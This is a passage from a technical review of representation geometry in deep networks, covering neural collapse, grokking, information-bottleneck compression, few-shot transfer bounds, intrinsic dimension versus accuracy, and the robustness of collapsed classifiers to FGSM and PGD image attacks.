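Here $p(c)$ is the share of class $c$, and $V_c$ is its total variance over all possible examples, including unseen ones. The distance from the class mean to the boundary with class $k$ is $m_{ck}$, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. A network confuses an example of class $c$ with class $k$ only if the example lies at least $m_{ck}$ from its class mean in the direction of that boundary. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of this to $v/(v + m_{ck}^2)$, where $v$ is the variance in that direction. Since $v$ can't exceed $V_c$, replacing it with $V_c$ gives the formula.

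In the example with cats at (4, 1, 1), the squared distance to each boundary is 4.5 and the variance is 1. The bound on the error for cats is 2/(1 + 4.5), or 36%. Halving every cat's distance from the mean reduces the variance to 1/4 and the bound to 11%. The actual error is zero in both cases. The bound would also be 36% if the cats varied only along (1, 1, 1), a direction in which no amount of variation can cause an error. So low variance is enough for a low error if the means are well placed, but high variance doesn't necessarily cause errors.

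Sakamoto and Sato then show that the gap between $V_c$ and the variance on the training set shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples in the class. The gap can also grow with the product of the layers' norms, which limits how far the network can stretch small differences between inputs. If a network has memorised its data with very large weights, the theorem allows its training examples to be tightly clustered while new ones are scattered.

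They also analyse how long collapse takes. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the training loss becomes small after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and the training variance after a number proportional to $1/(\lambda\eta)$. With a weight decay of 0.01, the variance takes 100 times longer, ignoring constants and logarithms. Grokking would then be the interval between fitting the training data and collapsing its representations.

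This part needs strong assumptions: gradient descent on squared error, layers that narrow towards the output, smooth activation functions, a special starting point, and no activation function on the final representation. The theorem guarantees collapse by the later time but doesn't rule out an earlier collapse, so the evidence for a delay comes from experiments.

In the main experiment, a four-layer network learned MNIST from starting weights eight times their usual size, which produces grokking. Within-class variance on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, long after training accuracy had saturated. By step 100,000, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88%. With stronger weight decay, the fall in variance and the rise in test accuracy both happened earlier. This agrees with the theory, but weight decay also shrinks the weights, and smaller weights can improve the match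 between training and new examples, according to Sakamoto and Sato's theorem. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of smaller weights from the effect of collapse.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Sakamoto and Sato argue that their findings are fully consistent with those of Han and colleagues, who measured something different. NCC is the variance within classes divided by the squared distance between class means, and these means already move apart while the network fits its training set. If two classes each keep a variance of 1 while the squared distance between their means grows from 2 to 18, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.06 even though neither class has become more compact. The growing distance could explain why NCC fell so early.

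Sakamoto and Sato partly avoid the problem by dividing by the squared length of the longest representation. Their measure still falls if the class means move away from the origin while the classes keep the same spread. The papers also report different tasks, modular arithmetic in one and mainly MNIST in the other, so the difference in timing may be real. Plotting both measures for the same networks would settle this.

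The difference in measures doesn't explain the suppression experiment, in which accuracy held while NCC rose. The two papers are still logically compatible, because low variance can be sufficient for good generalisation without being necessary, but they disagree about what triggers generalisation in grokking. One test would be to let a network memorise its training data, then prevent only the within-class variance from falling and see whether test accuracy still jumps. Han and colleagues instead suppressed collapse on CIFAR-10, where generalisation isn't delayed in ordinary training, and Sakamoto and Sato changed weight decay.

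### The information bottleneck

The idea that networks generalise by discarding information is older than the work on neural collapse. Mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much a representation $Z$ reveals about the input $X$. According to the information bottleneck principle of Tishby and colleagues, a good representation minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets how much the label matters. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has a fitting phase, in which the representation gains information about the label, and then a long compression phase, in which it loses information about the input. They proposed this loss as an explanation of why deep networks generalise.

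Saxe and colleagues objected that the compression phase depends on the activation function. It appeared with functions such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, but generally not with rectifier units, and networks without compression could generalise just as well. To see how tanh can produce it, suppose four images give a unit the inputs −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and a researcher estimates information by sorting the outputs into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The outputs fall into four bins, which gives 2 bits. If the weights grow fiftyfold, the outputs are extremely close to −1 or 1 and fill only two bins, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the four outputs still differ, so no information has been lost.

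Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, note that the true mutual information is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Estimates of it mostly describe how tightly the points cluster at the chosen bin size. To study mutual information, researchers have to add noise, restrict activations to a few values, or build networks that provably lose no information.

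### Reversible networks

A reversible network allows one to recover the input exactly from a later layer. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one by splitting each representation into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. Leaving out some reordering of the numbers, each block computes

$$(x, \tilde{x}) \to (\tilde{x},\; x + F(\tilde{x})).$$

The function $F$ can itself discard information. If $F$ squares its input, the pair (3, 5) becomes (5, 28). Squaring the 5 and subtracting the result from 28 recovers the 3.

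An experiment on ImageNet compared these networks with ordinary ones. The version in the third row pads the input with zeros, which makes its layers wider.

| Network | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet (partly reversible) | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wider | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, same size as its input | 29 million | 26.7% |

i-RevNet matched a ResNet's accuracy without discarding any information in its main layers, although a version similar in size to the ResNet was 2 percentage points less accurate. After those layers, i-RevNet averages each channel over the whole image and applies a rectifier, and both steps lose information. Gradual loss through the layers is therefore unnecessary for this accuracy, but some loss at the end may be needed.

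*i-RevNet* is weaker evidence about compression in the geometric sense, because Jacobsen and colleagues found that classes still contract and separate with depth, and that inverting the network is very sensitive to small changes. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reports competitive accuracy with a different design. Each block adds to its input a function that multiplies distances by at most a factor $c < 1$. Two points can never merge, but with $c = 0.9$ a block can still bring them ten times closer together. Ten such blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion, so a network that loses no information can still bring a class very close to a single point.

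### When the two kinds of compression part

A class can also lose information without tightening. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which random noise blurs each representation. If a class's representations have variance $a$ in one direction before the noise, and the noise has variance $b$, then $Z$ carries $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + a/b)$ bits in that direction about which member of the class it came from. The total variance is $a + b$, so if $a$ falls and $b$ rises by the same amount, $Z$ loses information while the class stays equally spread out.

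| Variance between members | Noise variance | Total variance | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 3.3 |

The first two classes carry the same information, although one has a hundredth of the other's variance. The tightest class carries the most information. Sakamoto and Sato prove an upper limit on the information that is irrelevant to the label, and this limit falls as classes tighten. But they keep the noise at a fixed proportion of the representation's scale, so the noise doesn't shrink when only the classes tighten.

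In June 2026, Adilova and colleagues reported measurements from about 500 trained networks with eight architectures on five datasets. Some networks learned how much noise to add to their representations, and the experimenters varied how strongly the loss favoured accuracy over discarding information. The others were trained with a fixed amount of noise and a penalty that directly encouraged or discouraged tight classes. In both groups, representations with tighter classes tended to contain more information about the input. On training data, the rank correlation between looseness and information was −0.75 in the first group and −0.46 in the second.

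The correlation varied across three sets of networks from the second group, from −0.54 where the networks underfitted to 0.27 where they trained normally and 0.37 where they overfitted. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well a network generalises may affect both quantities. This is only a conjecture, because the sets also differ in dataset or training settings, and information estimates in many dimensions depend on the estimator.

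In the first group, looser classes correlated strongly with lower training accuracy (−0.89), but the setting that loosened the classes also made the networks underfit. In the second group, where the penalty acted on tightness itself, the correlation was only −0.05. We would expect this drop if underfitting had produced most of the first correlation. In some runs the penalty encouraged clustering, so the result covers both tighter and looser classes.

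Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the estimation problem by using units that output only 0 or 1, so a layer's information about the input is finite and equals the entropy of its output patterns. An estimate from 10,000 test images can't exceed $\log_2 10{,}000$, about 13.3 bits, so they measured only small layers, mostly of ten units. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. In most runs with weight decay, the information fell by at least a quarter from its peak. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, the information ended just above $\log_2 10$ bits, which suggests roughly one pattern per digit.

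The table shows rank correlations between information in the last hidden layer and validation accuracy. A negative value means that more compressed networks were more accurate.

| Dataset | Network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, first layer of 1,024 units | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet5 (convolutional) | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Small fully connected | 0.38 |
| FashionMNIST | Small fully connected | 0.77 |
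| FashionMNIST | Fully connected with a bottleneck | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with other layer widths | 0.49 |

The small size of the bottleneck explains its result. The bottleneck had between two and ten units, and two binary units have only four patterns, so a network with a two-unit bottleneck can't get more than about 40% right on ten equally common classes. Some of the other correlations are still positive and others negative. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a representation can lose information either because the network drops irrelevant detail or because it underfits and drops detail it needs. They mostly varied weight decay, which can cause either.

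### Changing the optimiser

An optimiser uses the gradient of the loss to update a network's weights. The common optimisers Adam and AdamW differ mainly in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the sum separately for each weight ("coupled" decay). AdamW rescales only the gradient and shrinks the weights in a separate step ("decoupled" decay). Because of this difference, researchers can change the degree of collapse by switching optimisers, while keeping the data and architecture fixed.

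Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six optimisers in over 3,900 runs, mainly on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They analysed the roughly 2,500 main-grid runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy. In a typical comparison on FashionMNIST, the measure of within-class variance (NC1) ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, while the mismatch between class means and final-layer weights (NC3) ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. They conclude that adaptive optimisers need coupled weight decay to produce full neural collapse.

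They then moved from AdamW to Adam in small steps, keeping the total weight decay constant. Collapse became steadily stronger, while validation accuracy stayed about the same. The test used a small ResNet on MNIST, where most good networks score close to 100%, so a modest benefit from collapse would be hard to see.

A low training loss also doesn't guarantee collapse. Two runs that differed only in momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over to the next, reached almost the same loss but clearly different degrees of collapse. The degree of collapse therefore depends on how a network reaches a low loss as well as on how low the loss is, which qualifies Hui and colleagues' view that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation.

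The Adam comparison is less informative about compression than about the other parts of neural collapse. When Zhao and colleagues picked each optimiser's run with the best match between means and weights, NC1 was 0.01 for AdamW and 0.04 for Adam, so AdamW can compress classes very tightly. But it consistently fails to make the final weights of all classes sum to zero. The rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2) in the earlier example do sum to zero, but adding the same vector to every row would change all the class scores of an image by the same amount and leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. This part of the difference between Adam and AdamW therefore can't affect accuracy directly.

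## Which directions of variance matter

A class can spread widely without being confused with another class if the spread is perpendicular to the line joining their means. Measures of total variance include this spread as well as spread along the line, so they can make a representation look uncollapsed even when its classes are well separated.

### A wide class that is easy to recognise

Suppose a layer has 500 units and the means of two classes are 10 apart. Each class has variance 1 in each of the 500 directions, for a total of 500. The squared distance between the means is 100, so the CDNV is 5, compared with about 0.06 for the cats and dogs in the earlier example. A typical point lies about 22 from its own class mean, more than twice the distance between the means.

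The nearest-mean rule still works very well. Let $d$ be the distance between the means, $u$ the direction from the first mean to the second, and $r$ the offset of a point in the first class from its own mean. The point's squared distance from the wrong mean, minus its squared distance from the right one, is

$$\|r - du\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = d^2 - 2d\,(r \cdot u).$$

The other 499 directions cancel out, so the rule makes a mistake only if $r \cdot u$, the offset along the line between the means, reaches $d/2 = 5$. This offset has a standard deviation of 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/25 of any distribution lies five or more standard deviations from its mean, so the error rate is at most 4%. If the offsets are normally distributed, it is about one in 3.5 million.

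*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, by Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (March 2026), builds on a measure that keeps only this part of the variance, the directional CDNV:

$$\tilde{V} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r \cdot u)}{d^2}.$$

In the example, $\tilde{V}$ is 0.01, and the ordinary CDNV is 500 times larger. The error with known means is at most $4\tilde{V}$, again 4%. Cantelli's inequality, which counts deviations in one direction only, lowers this slightly to $4\tilde{V}/(1+4\tilde{V})$, or 3.8%. No better bound is possible from the variance alone. If one point in 26 has an offset of 5 and the rest have an offset of −0.2, the mean is 0, the variance is 1, and 1/26 of the class, or 3.8%, reaches the boundary.

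With more classes, each pair of classes has its own line, but all these lines fit into $C - 1$ dimensions for $C$ classes. Variance in the remaining directions does not harm the nearest-mean rule. With ten classes and 512 units, 503 directions remain, as in Verma and colleagues' corollary about Manifold Mixup.

### When the means come from a few examples

The calculation assumes that the classifier uses the true means. In few-shot learning, it estimates each mean by averaging only $s$ labelled examples of the class, called shots. In the example, this estimate has variance $1/s$ in each direction, or $500/s$ in total. With one shot, it is typically 22 away from the true mean. The line joining the two estimated means then points mostly in irrelevant directions, so variance in those directions starts to cause mistakes.

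The number of mistakes that irrelevant variance causes depends on how it is spread across directions. The table compares the example with a second pair of classes that also have variance 1 along the line between their means, but have the other 499 units of variance in a single direction. The total variance and the directional CDNV are the same in both cases. The error rates are approximate and assume normal distributions.

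| Labelled examples per class | Error, variance in 500 directions | Error, variance mostly in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 16% |
| Means known exactly | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |

When the variance is spread across 500 dimensions, the error in an estimated class mean is almost perpendicular to a new point's offset from its own class mean, so the error barely affects how the point is classified. When nearly all the variance lies in one direction, the error and the offset both lie along it. With ten examples per class, the estimated means then typically differ by about 10 in that direction, which is as much as they differ in the direction that separates the true means, and the boundary between the classes tilts by about 45 degrees.

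The classes that vary in fewer directions are much harder to learn from a few examples, at least with the nearest-mean rule. A classifier that also estimated the variance in each direction could learn to give less weight to the direction with the most variance. Compressing a class into fewer directions helps the nearest-mean rule if it removes variance, but not if it moves the same variance into one irrelevant direction.

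### Bounds from total variance

Galanti and colleagues used total variance to explain why a network trained on some classes can learn others from a few examples. They proved that the expected error of the nearest-mean rule on $k$ new classes is at most

$$16(k-1)\,V\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right),$$

where $V$ is the CDNV of the new classes. If each class is spherically symmetric, meaning that it looks the same from every direction, the last factor becomes $\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{s}$, where $p$ is the number of units. The variance along any one line is then only $1/p$ of the total.

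The general bound is useless for the 500-direction example because it exceeds 80 for any number of shots. The symmetric version drops below 50% at 236 shots and approaches 16% as the number of shots grows.

To connect $V$ to training, Galanti and colleagues assumed that the old and new classes are random draws from the same distribution of classes. Under this assumption, a network that compresses many old classes should compress new ones too. The assumption fits a random split of one dataset's classes better than a move from, say, birds to cars.

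Their experiments supported the prediction. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on new five-class tasks. Training on more classes made the training classes less compact but the new classes more compact, and five-shot accuracy rose. On most datasets, the new classes still had a fairly large CDNV compared with the training classes, yet few-shot accuracy was reasonable. We would expect this if much of the remaining variance were harmless, but these experiments did not measure its direction.

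The proof had a weakness, which the same researchers pointed out a year later. If there are infinitely many possible classes, some pairs must have means that are arbitrarily close together, so the average CDNV can be infinite even when the error is small. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, therefore bound the error directly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound has the form

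$$(k-1)\left[V_{\text{train}} + \frac{B\,N(f)\sqrt{q}}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\right)\right].$$

Here $V_{\text{train}}$ is the average CDNV on the training set, which has $l$ classes with $m$ examples each. $N(f)$ is the product of the norms of the layers' weights, $B$ is the largest input length, $q$ is the number of layers, and $\Lambda$ is the smallest distance between two class means. The bound approaches zero if the training classes collapse as $l$ and $m$ grow, while $N(f)$, $B$ and $q$ stay bounded and $\Lambda$ doesn't shrink to zero.

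The constants make the bound far too large to be useful for real networks. For five new classes with five shots, the first term is about 870 times $V_{\text{train}}$. The term with $1/\sqrt{l}$ has a coefficient of 14,200, and $\Lambda$ can't exceed $2BN(f)$, so the bound stays above 1 unless the network trains on more than 50 million classes. Galanti and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that such bounds are typically loose.

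They also show that a low error doesn't require a low CDNV. If two classes lie on circles of radius 1 whose centres are 4 apart, the CDNV is 1/16, but no point is near the boundary. A second version of the theorem depends much less on variance and instead uses the share of training points too close to the boundary.

### Bounds from variance along the decision line

The 2026 bound by Luthra and colleagues separates the harmful variance from the cost of estimating the means. For two classes with equal variance and at least ten shots, the error is at most

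$$4\tilde{V} + \left(\sqrt{E_1} + \sqrt{E_2} + \sqrt{E_3}\right)^2,$$

with

$$E_1 = \frac{4V^2 + V}{s}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{V}{s}, \qquad E_3 = \frac{\Theta + 2(s-1)V^2}{s^3}.$$

$V$ now adds the variances of both classes, so it is twice the CDNV used above. $\Theta$ measures how often points lie extremely far from their class mean. When the variances are unequal, there is also a correction factor, which approaches 1 as the number of shots grows. With more than two classes, the bound adds these terms over the possible wrong answers.

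The first term remains however many shots there are, and only variance along the line between the class means contributes to it. Total variance appears in the remaining terms, which shrink roughly in proportion to $1/s$. An earlier directional bound had terms that shrank only as $1/\sqrt{s}$.

The theorem needs fewer assumptions than that of Galanti and colleagues. The representation must be fixed, the labelled examples must be random draws from equally common classes, and the true mean must on average be the better match. The new classes don't have to be related to the old ones. But the bound requires knowing the new classes' variance, and it doesn't explain why training would make that variance small in the right directions.

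In the 500-direction example, $V$ is 10 and $E_1$ is $410/s$. The bound falls below 50% only with more than 1,200 shots, although the true error is 0.03% with ten. The bound is this loose because it uses the total variance, regardless of how many directions that variance is spread over. It must therefore also hold for the second pair of classes in the table, which has an error of 32% with ten shots.

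### What self-supervised networks compress

Self-supervised training uses no class labels, so nothing directly pushes the members of a class together. Luthra and colleagues trained networks with four such methods on Mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. The directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and in some runs rose for a while.

Variance along the line between two class means also collapsed much faster than variance at right angles to it. Total variance at right angles is summed over hundreds of directions, so it would be larger anyway, but Luthra and colleagues also report the variance for 1, 10 and 100 directions.

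The collapse along the decision line is still incomplete. Even when the class means are known, Cantelli's inequality only bounds the two-class error at about 11% for a directional CDNV of 0.03, and at about 34% for 0.13. With five classes, the four possible wrong answers raise the 11% bound to more than 40%. Real errors are usually lower, because these bounds must hold for the worst possible distribution.

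They also tested the bound on pretrained networks, using random pairs of Mini-ImageNet classes. With a moderate number of shots, the bound fell below 50%, the error rate from guessing, while the earlier directional bound stayed above it. This is progress, but a bound below 50% only guarantees better accuracy than chance. Several of the networks had also been trained, without labels, on images from ImageNet, which contains Mini-ImageNet, so the classes were not entirely new to them.

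### One representation for several tasks

Variance that is irrelevant to one task can be necessary for another. Suppose images vary independently in colour and shape. If the line between the red and blue class means also separated squares from circles, red squares and red circles would lie at different positions along it, which would raise the red class's directional CDNV.

With two equally common colours and two equally common shapes, this argument gives a limit. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between the colour means and the shape means, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two lines. Differences in shape add at least $(d_2 \cos\theta)^2/4$ to the variance along the colour line of at least one colour class, so

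$$|\cos\theta| \leq \frac{2d_1}{d_2}\sqrt{\tilde{V}_1},$$

where $\tilde{V}_1$ is the larger directional CDNV of the two colour classes. If both pairs of means are equally far apart and $\tilde{V}_1$ is 0.01, the cosine is at most 0.2, and the lines are within 12 degrees of a right angle. Luthra and colleagues prove a version for any number of classes.

The experiments used artificial images that varied in colour, background, shape and size. At the start of self-supervised training, the decision lines for different properties overlapped substantially. The typical cosine between them then fell close to zero for several properties at once, so those lines became nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore compress its representation along every task's decision line and still keep each class varied enough for the other tasks. Real categories are rarely independent, so this arrangement may not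 appear with photographs.

This also refines the argument that compression harms transfer. Full neural collapse removes within-class variance in every direction, including those that separate classes introduced later, while directional collapse removes it only in directions where it would make the network confuse classes.

### Does low dimension predict accuracy?

Other researchers have compared many networks to see whether the more accurate ones have lower-dimensional representations. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues reported that, among convolutional networks trained with labels, those with a lower intrinsic dimension in the final hidden layer tended to be more accurate. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether lower dimension goes with higher or lower accuracy.

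In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) measured the participation ratio of 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families. This ratio counts the linear directions along which the representations vary, and it was computed over all images together. Classifiers with higher ratios tended to be more accurate. In June 2026, Mordacq and colleagues compared two measures with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet across 33 pretrained self-supervised and vision–language models.

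| Study | Networks | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Supervised convolutional networks | Intrinsic dimension | Negative |
| Mordacq and colleagues | 33 pretrained models | Intrinsic dimension | −0.74 |
| Mordacq and colleagues | 33 pretrained models | Effective rank | 0.49 |
| Yadav | 52 ImageNet classifiers | Participation ratio | 0.67 |
| Yadav | 8 language models, two classes | Participation ratio | −0.96 |

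Mordacq and colleagues' figures are rank correlations. Yadav's figure for the 52 classifiers adjusts for the number of parameters. Without the adjustment it is 0.50. The adjusted figure is 0.75 with CIFAR-10 images as input.

A curved set of points can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank, so the opposite signs for these two measures are consistent. As Mordacq and colleagues trained a network with the self-supervised method DINO, intrinsic dimension fell, effective rank rose and accuracy improved.

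They estimate intrinsic dimension from the length of the shortest tree that connects all the points. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, this length grows roughly as $n^{(d-1)/d}$. Adding points to a curve hardly lengthens the tree, but quadrupling the number of points on a surface roughly doubles its length. The slope of log length against log $n$ is therefore about $(d-1)/d$, so a slope of 0.9 means ten dimensions.

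They explain the link with accuracy through Konz and Mazurowski's upper bound on test loss, which is roughly proportional to $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ labelled training examples and $d$ dimensions. With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 for ten dimensions and 0.50 for twenty. More dimensions leave larger gaps between neighbouring examples, and the network has to interpolate across them. Because the bound is only an upper limit, two networks of equal dimension can have different errors.

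The 33 models also differ in size, architecture and training data, all of which could affect both dimension and accuracy. A fairer test varies one method's settings while keeping the architecture and dataset fixed. Mordacq and colleagues did this for three methods, and the table shows the ImageNet accuracy of the network each rule would pick.

| Training method | Lowest intrinsic dimension | Highest effective rank | Best available |
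|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 65.5% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| DINO | 65.5% | 63.6% | 69.1% |
| I-JEPA | 66.4% | 61.9% | 66.5% |

Intrinsic dimension is the better guide for two of the methods. Effective rank is better for the third, whose training objective directly encourages spread. Choosing a network by either measure avoids the worst ones, which score between 37.5% and 49.0%, but low intrinsic dimension does not reliably identify the best one.

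### The number of classes can reverse the sign

The number of classes may explain why Yadav finds both positive and negative correlations using the same measure. Under full neural collapse with $C$ classes, each class shrinks to a point and only the evenly spread class means differ, so the participation ratio of all the data together is $C - 1$. A highly compressed network should therefore have a participation ratio near 1 for two classes but up to 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes, if its last layer is wide enough.

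Yadav's smaller experiments mostly fit this explanation. SST-2 involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. MNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Classes | Value at full collapse | Least accurate network | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 1 | 4.43 (83.5% accuracy) | 1.27 (95.3%) |
| MNLI | 3 | 2 | 5.21 (65.5%) | 1.89 (81.8%) |
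| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 1.9 (84.0%) | 4.2 (95.3%) |

In each row, the more accurate network has a dimension closer to the value for full collapse, although dimension falls in the first two rows and rises in the third. Yadav instead attributes the positive correlation to richer representations. Richness within classes and separation between them both raise the pooled value, so measuring the spectrum of each class separately could distinguish the two explanations. Roth and colleagues' finding that unseen classes benefit from a more even overall spectrum is ambiguous for the same reason.

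Another of Yadav's experiments fits neither explanation. In it, a ResNet18 with 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a dimension of 9.8, while the ResNet18 in the comparison above had 94.4% accuracy and a dimension of 4.1. The two experiments may have measured the representation differently, but if they didn't, higher dimension doesn't go with higher accuracy even for one architecture on one dataset.

The ImageNet figures also understate the differences between networks, because Yadav used only 2,000 images per network. By Chun and colleagues' formula, a true participation ratio of 999 would appear as about 666 with that sample size, while lower ratios would be reduced less.

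### Removing directions and adding noise

Yadav also changed the representations of trained networks to test for causation. In one experiment, Yadav kept only the highest-variance directions of the 512 in the 86.8% ResNet18's representation.

| Directions kept | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 48 | −0.03 |
| 16 | −0.02 |
| 9 | −0.05 |
| 8 | −3.02 |
| 7 | −5.18 |

Accuracy starts to fall when fewer than nine directions remain, and nine is the maximum number of independent directions in which ten class means can differ. The other 503 directions contributed almost nothing to the classifier's decisions. This is good evidence that a trained classifier can ignore most directions, but it doesn't show that compressing them during training would have improved accuracy.

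In the other experiment, Yadav added random noise to the last hidden layer. Dimension rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 across three networks. Yadav concludes that the change in geometry lowered accuracy, but noise can also lower accuracy directly by pushing points across a decision boundary. The ResNet18 lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy when its dimension rose from 9.8 to 229, while a DenseNet121 lost 75.7 points when its dimension rose by 666. Noise restricted to directions that don't affect the final layer's output would raise the dimension without changing any prediction.

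### A bound with effective dimension in every layer

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason to prefer low dimension. For a fully connected network trained on $n$ examples, they show that the gap between test and training loss is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l} (d_l + d_{l-1})\, d_{\text{eff},\,l-1}},$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $d_{\text{eff},\,l-1}$ is a soft count of the directions that its inputs occupy. With 50,000 examples, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs contributes about 1.43 by itself if its inputs use 100 directions, and 0.45 if they use ten. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

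Li and Xu's bound is compatible with Yadav's positive correlation, because it limits the gap between training and test loss, and a network with a small gap can still be inaccurate on both training and test data. The bound also sums over all the layers, while Yadav's correlation concerns the output alone. Li and Xu pool the classes too, so their bound is lower when a network uses few directions overall, whether or not each class is compact. Computing the bound from training data alone requires an extra condition on the representations, and Li and Xu leave open when real networks satisfy it.

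### Where the measurements do conflict

Schulte and Rügamer find that estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers, even for single classes. This is consistent with the correlation Ansuini and colleagues found by comparing the final layers of different networks, but it raises doubts about how to interpret that correlation.

The dimension estimates use ratios of distances between neighbours, and these ratios can change even when the dimension doesn't. In the early layers of the language models that Schulte and Rügamer examined, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If a typical point's two nearest neighbours move from distances of 1 and 1.1 to 2 and 2.1, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the dimension estimated from the median ratio doubles from about 7 to 14. The estimates also fall further below the true dimension as it grows, so they can understate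 the differences between networks.

Two studies disagree about how intrinsic dimension relates to the spread of variance over straight directions. Schulte and Rügamer find that the two rise and fall together through the layers, whereas Mordacq and colleagues find that they move in opposite directions during training and correlate with accuracy in opposite ways. The results may differ because the studies used different estimators, one based on neighbour distances and the other on trees, or because one compared layers and the other compared networks.

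Applying both estimators to every layer of the same networks would help settle this. Schulte and Rügamer propose that, at minimum, the values of any such estimator should not rise from one layer to the next. Mordacq and colleagues measured only the final representation, so their results don't show whether the tree-based estimator meets this requirement.

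## Attacks, altered images and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from ordinary photographs of the training classes. A network may also receive images that an attacker has changed, images that have been rotated or enlarged, and images of classes outside its training set. Compression gives little protection against attacks, and its effect on altered images is unclear, but it can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

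### One step or many

An attacker who knows a network's weights can work out which small change to each pixel raises the loss fastest. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\ell$ is the loss for the correct label, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change to each pixel within $\epsilon$.

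The table gives the percentage accuracy that Verma and colleagues report under the single-step attack. The last row comes from Madry and colleagues, who trained their networks on images attacked with seven-step PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 36.32 | – | 21.49 |
| Input mixup | 71.51 | 40.7 | 56.98 |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.50 | 44.96 | 65.91 |
| Training on attacked images | 56.10 | – | 72.80 |

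Manifold Mixup more than doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10 under single-step attacks. Input mixup alone achieved 85% of that gain, so much of it, as with ordinary test accuracy, probably has little to do with flattening. Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement against multi-step attacks such as PGD. Images that fool the network evidently still lie close to the originals, but single-step attacks miss many of them.

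A gap like this can indicate gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient misleading without making the network robust. To check for it, Verma and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the total change. Accuracy fell to 0%, and they conclude that masking is not the main reason for their gains. But an attacker with no limit can change an image of a cat until it really looks like a dog. The check shows that following the gradients eventually leads to errors, though the first gradient could still be a poor guide to errors close to the original image.

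### Why a flat class can be easy to attack

Manifold Mixup constrains the decision boundary only along the lines that join pairs of training examples. Verma and colleagues therefore did not expect it to protect against attacks in every direction.

More generally, flattening describes how the representations of real images vary, while an attack exploits the network's response to changes that never occur in real images. In the earlier example, a cat at (4, 1, 1) is 2.12 from the boundary with the dogs. Suppose the network also responds to a faint pixel pattern that no natural photograph contains, and adding the pattern at strength $s$ moves the representation by $100s$ towards the dog mean. Every real cat image can still be represented exactly at the class mean, because none contains the pattern. But an attacker who adds it at strength 0.03 moves a cat by 3, well past the boundary.

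### Attacked images leap between clusters

Neural collapse did not protect the networks that Su and colleagues attacked. Papyan and colleagues had suggested that it helps defend against attacks, which is plausible because collapse puts the class means as far apart as possible. Su and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet18 networks until their representations of the training images collapsed. They then attacked those same images with ten PGD steps, changing no pixel of the CIFAR-10 images by more than 8/255 of its range. Accuracy fell to 0%, although every image had started close to its class mean.

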